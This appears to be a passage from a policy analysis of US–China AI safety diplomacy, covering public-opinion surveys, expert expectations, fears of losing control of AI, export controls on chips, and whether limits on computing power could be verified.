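Camp and Bachman also want more engineers in unofficial talks. They cite a count of eight unofficial or semi-official US–China dialogues on AI since 2022, only two of which focused on the safety of the most advanced models. Most participants came from foreign policy or the military. One of the dialogues, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, has produced a glossary of AI terms. The recommendation calls for slight caution because it would give Sandia's own staff a part in future talks, but a shortage of engineers would be a real problem in any discussion of testing.

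### What the public thinks

No pair of surveys appears to have asked Americans and Chinese people the same question about cooperating on AI. The closest Chinese evidence is Corvino and Li's *Survey* (2024), which asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024 whether they agreed that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". About 61 per cent disagreed and 26 per cent agreed.

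Students who disagreed did not necessarily support cooperation, since a student who expected AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments did should also have disagreed. The students had to give a WeChat identity to receive a small payment, and Corvino and Li warn that some may have preferred answers in line with official policy, which favours cooperation. They also caution that students at the two most elite universities do not represent the country.

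In a 2023 US poll, 59 per cent of voters supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare and 20 per cent did not. The question covered only drone warfare, not AI safety in general. In another poll by the same institute that autumn, 71 per cent of Americans disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. Many Americans evidently want both an agreement with China and restrictions on selling it technology.

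A broader question that did not mention AI produced a similar majority. In a survey by the Committee of 100, a Chinese American civic group, 59 per cent of US citizens wanted Washington to work more closely with Beijing on issues affecting both countries (Zhou, 2026, *Survey finds bipartisan support for Sino-US cooperation*). The survey took place in June 2025, according to The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026).

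Survey results on the AI race are less consistent. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports strong support for staying ahead of China. But *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters polled in April 2026 preferred stricter AI regulation even if it might cause the United States to lose its lead. People can want both the lead and strict rules, so their answers depend on whether they are asked to choose. Many also doubt that the United States is ahead. In June 2026, 36 per cent of American adults thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 per cent thought the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*.

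People in China seem to worry more about the United States than about uncontrolled AI. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) reports an online survey of 2,000 adults, conducted by a Tsinghua institute in July and September 2025. Respondents rated threats to China from 1 to 5. Strategic competition with the United States averaged 3.60 and technological blockade 3.28. The use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields averaged 3.05, and uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI 2.86. About 79 per cent thought the United States was trying to contain China's rise.

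These surveys suggest that American voters would probably not stop a president from making a modest agreement with Beijing. They are less informative about China, where leaders do not face competitive elections.

### How far specialists expect the talks to go

No one appears to have systematically surveyed specialists on this question either, so evidence of their views has to come from what individuals have written or told reporters.

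Sullivan, one of the more hopeful experts, thinks the Lima statement showed that the two countries can manage some risks while competing, and he wants regular talks between senior officials to build on it. But he also thinks AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because the same model can advance medical research and help kill people, private companies do most of the AI work in the United States, and nobody knows how capable AI will become. He argues that these difficulties are a reason to start soon, since the rules for nuclear weapons took years to devise, which is a good reason to try but doesn't show that the effort will succeed.

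Some Chinese scholars are hopeful too. On the first day of the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua published *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026). She called AI one of the few areas where meaningful cooperation was still possible, but worried that Washington's talk of winning a race would waste the opportunity.

A second group expects useful but narrow results. Triolo and Chan expect the two governments to concentrate on warning each other about serious accidents. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do about them at home. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could support later ones, a view close to Sullivan's.

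Even modest hopes for the US–China talks may be too high. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), written a month after the Geneva meeting, called a hotline for AI incidents "of questionable value" because earlier crisis lines between the two countries had worked badly. It also considered a formal treaty unlikely and warned that parallel statements would be hard to verify, which is true of the Lima statement made five months after the article.

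McGuire has the lowest expectations. VOA reports that after the Washington summit he said its results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, although he thought talks could still build some confidence. Before the Beijing summit, he argued for "maximum pressure" through tighter chip controls because he thought the alternatives were to relax them and hope for Chinese goodwill or to wait for a frightening accident. He put the American lead at eight months and thought closing loopholes, such as smuggling and renting chips abroad, could extend it to 18 or 24 months.

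McGuire accepts that China would have little leverage, so even if his plan brings Beijing to negotiate, China might sign a poor deal while weak and abandon it after catching up. McGuire would reply that the alternatives are worse, and that Washington has never applied full pressure because the loopholes have stayed open. His plan is therefore hard to judge from the record so far.

Sullivan and McGuire are closer on policy than this suggests. Both served under Biden and support export controls and talks. They disagree mainly about whether talks can achieve much before China falls further behind.

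Unlike McGuire, Chinese critics of the controls want Washington to ease the pressure first. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), Li Haidong, a professor at the China Foreign Affairs University, accused the United States of weaponising AI to preserve its advantage. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told the same state-run newspaper that American hardliners would not change, but that China still hoped to cooperate. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) objects that export controls and technological blockades are breaking up the international networks countries use to respond to risks. The criticism matches Beijing's official position, but it deserves consideration because these controls do restrict contact between the people who would have to work together.

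### Whether both governments fear losing control

Much of this disagreement comes down to facts. One is whether both governments worry enough about losing control of AI to give something up.

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, issued at a summit in Britain in November 2023, which warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, 2024). However, Siddiqui and colleagues found far more discussion of these issues in American domestic documents from about that time than in Chinese ones. Xi's warnings in 2026 suggest that Chinese concern has grown.

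This is compatible with McGuire's claim that Beijing worries more about falling behind, since a government can sincerely fear both. The Chinese survey shows a similar ranking among the public, though it is only weak evidence of what leaders think.

Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown that it would slow its own companies down, although by 2026 both were worried enough to agree on a warning channel. People usually ask whether Beijing would do so, but the question applies to Washington too. Vice President Vance said in 2025 that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety", and Trump has ruled out rules that would destroy a great deal of economic value.

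### Whether chips can stay out of the talks

McGuire wants a dialogue confined to safety, with export controls off the agenda. He says Washington sent technical experts to the Geneva talks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chips. This is somewhat oversimplified, because China's delegation also included its ministries of science and industry. But the Chinese did raise the export controls, and according to China-US Focus they also proposed joint AI research and development, which American officials were likely to resist for the same security reasons that led to the controls.

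The dispute over who may buy chips did not prevent the Lima statement, and it need not prevent warnings about runaway programs, since these do not require either side to settle it.

Negotiations over a limit on computing power, the most obvious way to limit AI development, would have to include chips. The two governments would have to decide how much computing power each could have, and Washington already uses export controls to try to limit China's. Beijing would hardly accept a shared limit while Washington kept the right to impose a lower one. Talks about incidents, and probably some exchanges on testing, can leave chips out.

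### Whether anyone could verify a limit

McGuire writes that any agreement constraining Chinese AI would be "impossible to verify". Yet his plan relies on Beijing fearing detection, which he thinks superior American models would make possible. If he is right about those models, Washington would be better than Beijing at checking on the other side, so China would have little reason to trust the arrangement.

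Sullivan calls verification "more vexing" than in nuclear arms control because inspectors can count missiles but not an algorithm's abilities. Bucknall and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because they have an easier task in mind, which is to check how much computing power a company used rather than everything its model can do. They suggest borrowing from the Open Skies Treaty, whose members could fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Data-centre inspectors might similarly use tools that measure little besides computing power.

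These tools are at an early stage. They would have to resist tampering, and governments might need a second check, such as tracing particular shipments of chips. Even reliable tools would cover only the data centres that inspectors knew about. McGuire is therefore probably right that the two countries could not verify a serious limit today, but "impossible" is too strong because researchers have only begun to work on the problem.

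The United States and China could jointly test ways to measure computing power before agreeing to any limit. American and Soviet scientists did this for nuclear explosions during the Cold War, and Bucknall and colleagues credit that work with helping later arms control. A joint project would show whether the methods work, and China's willingness to join would be informative even if they did not.
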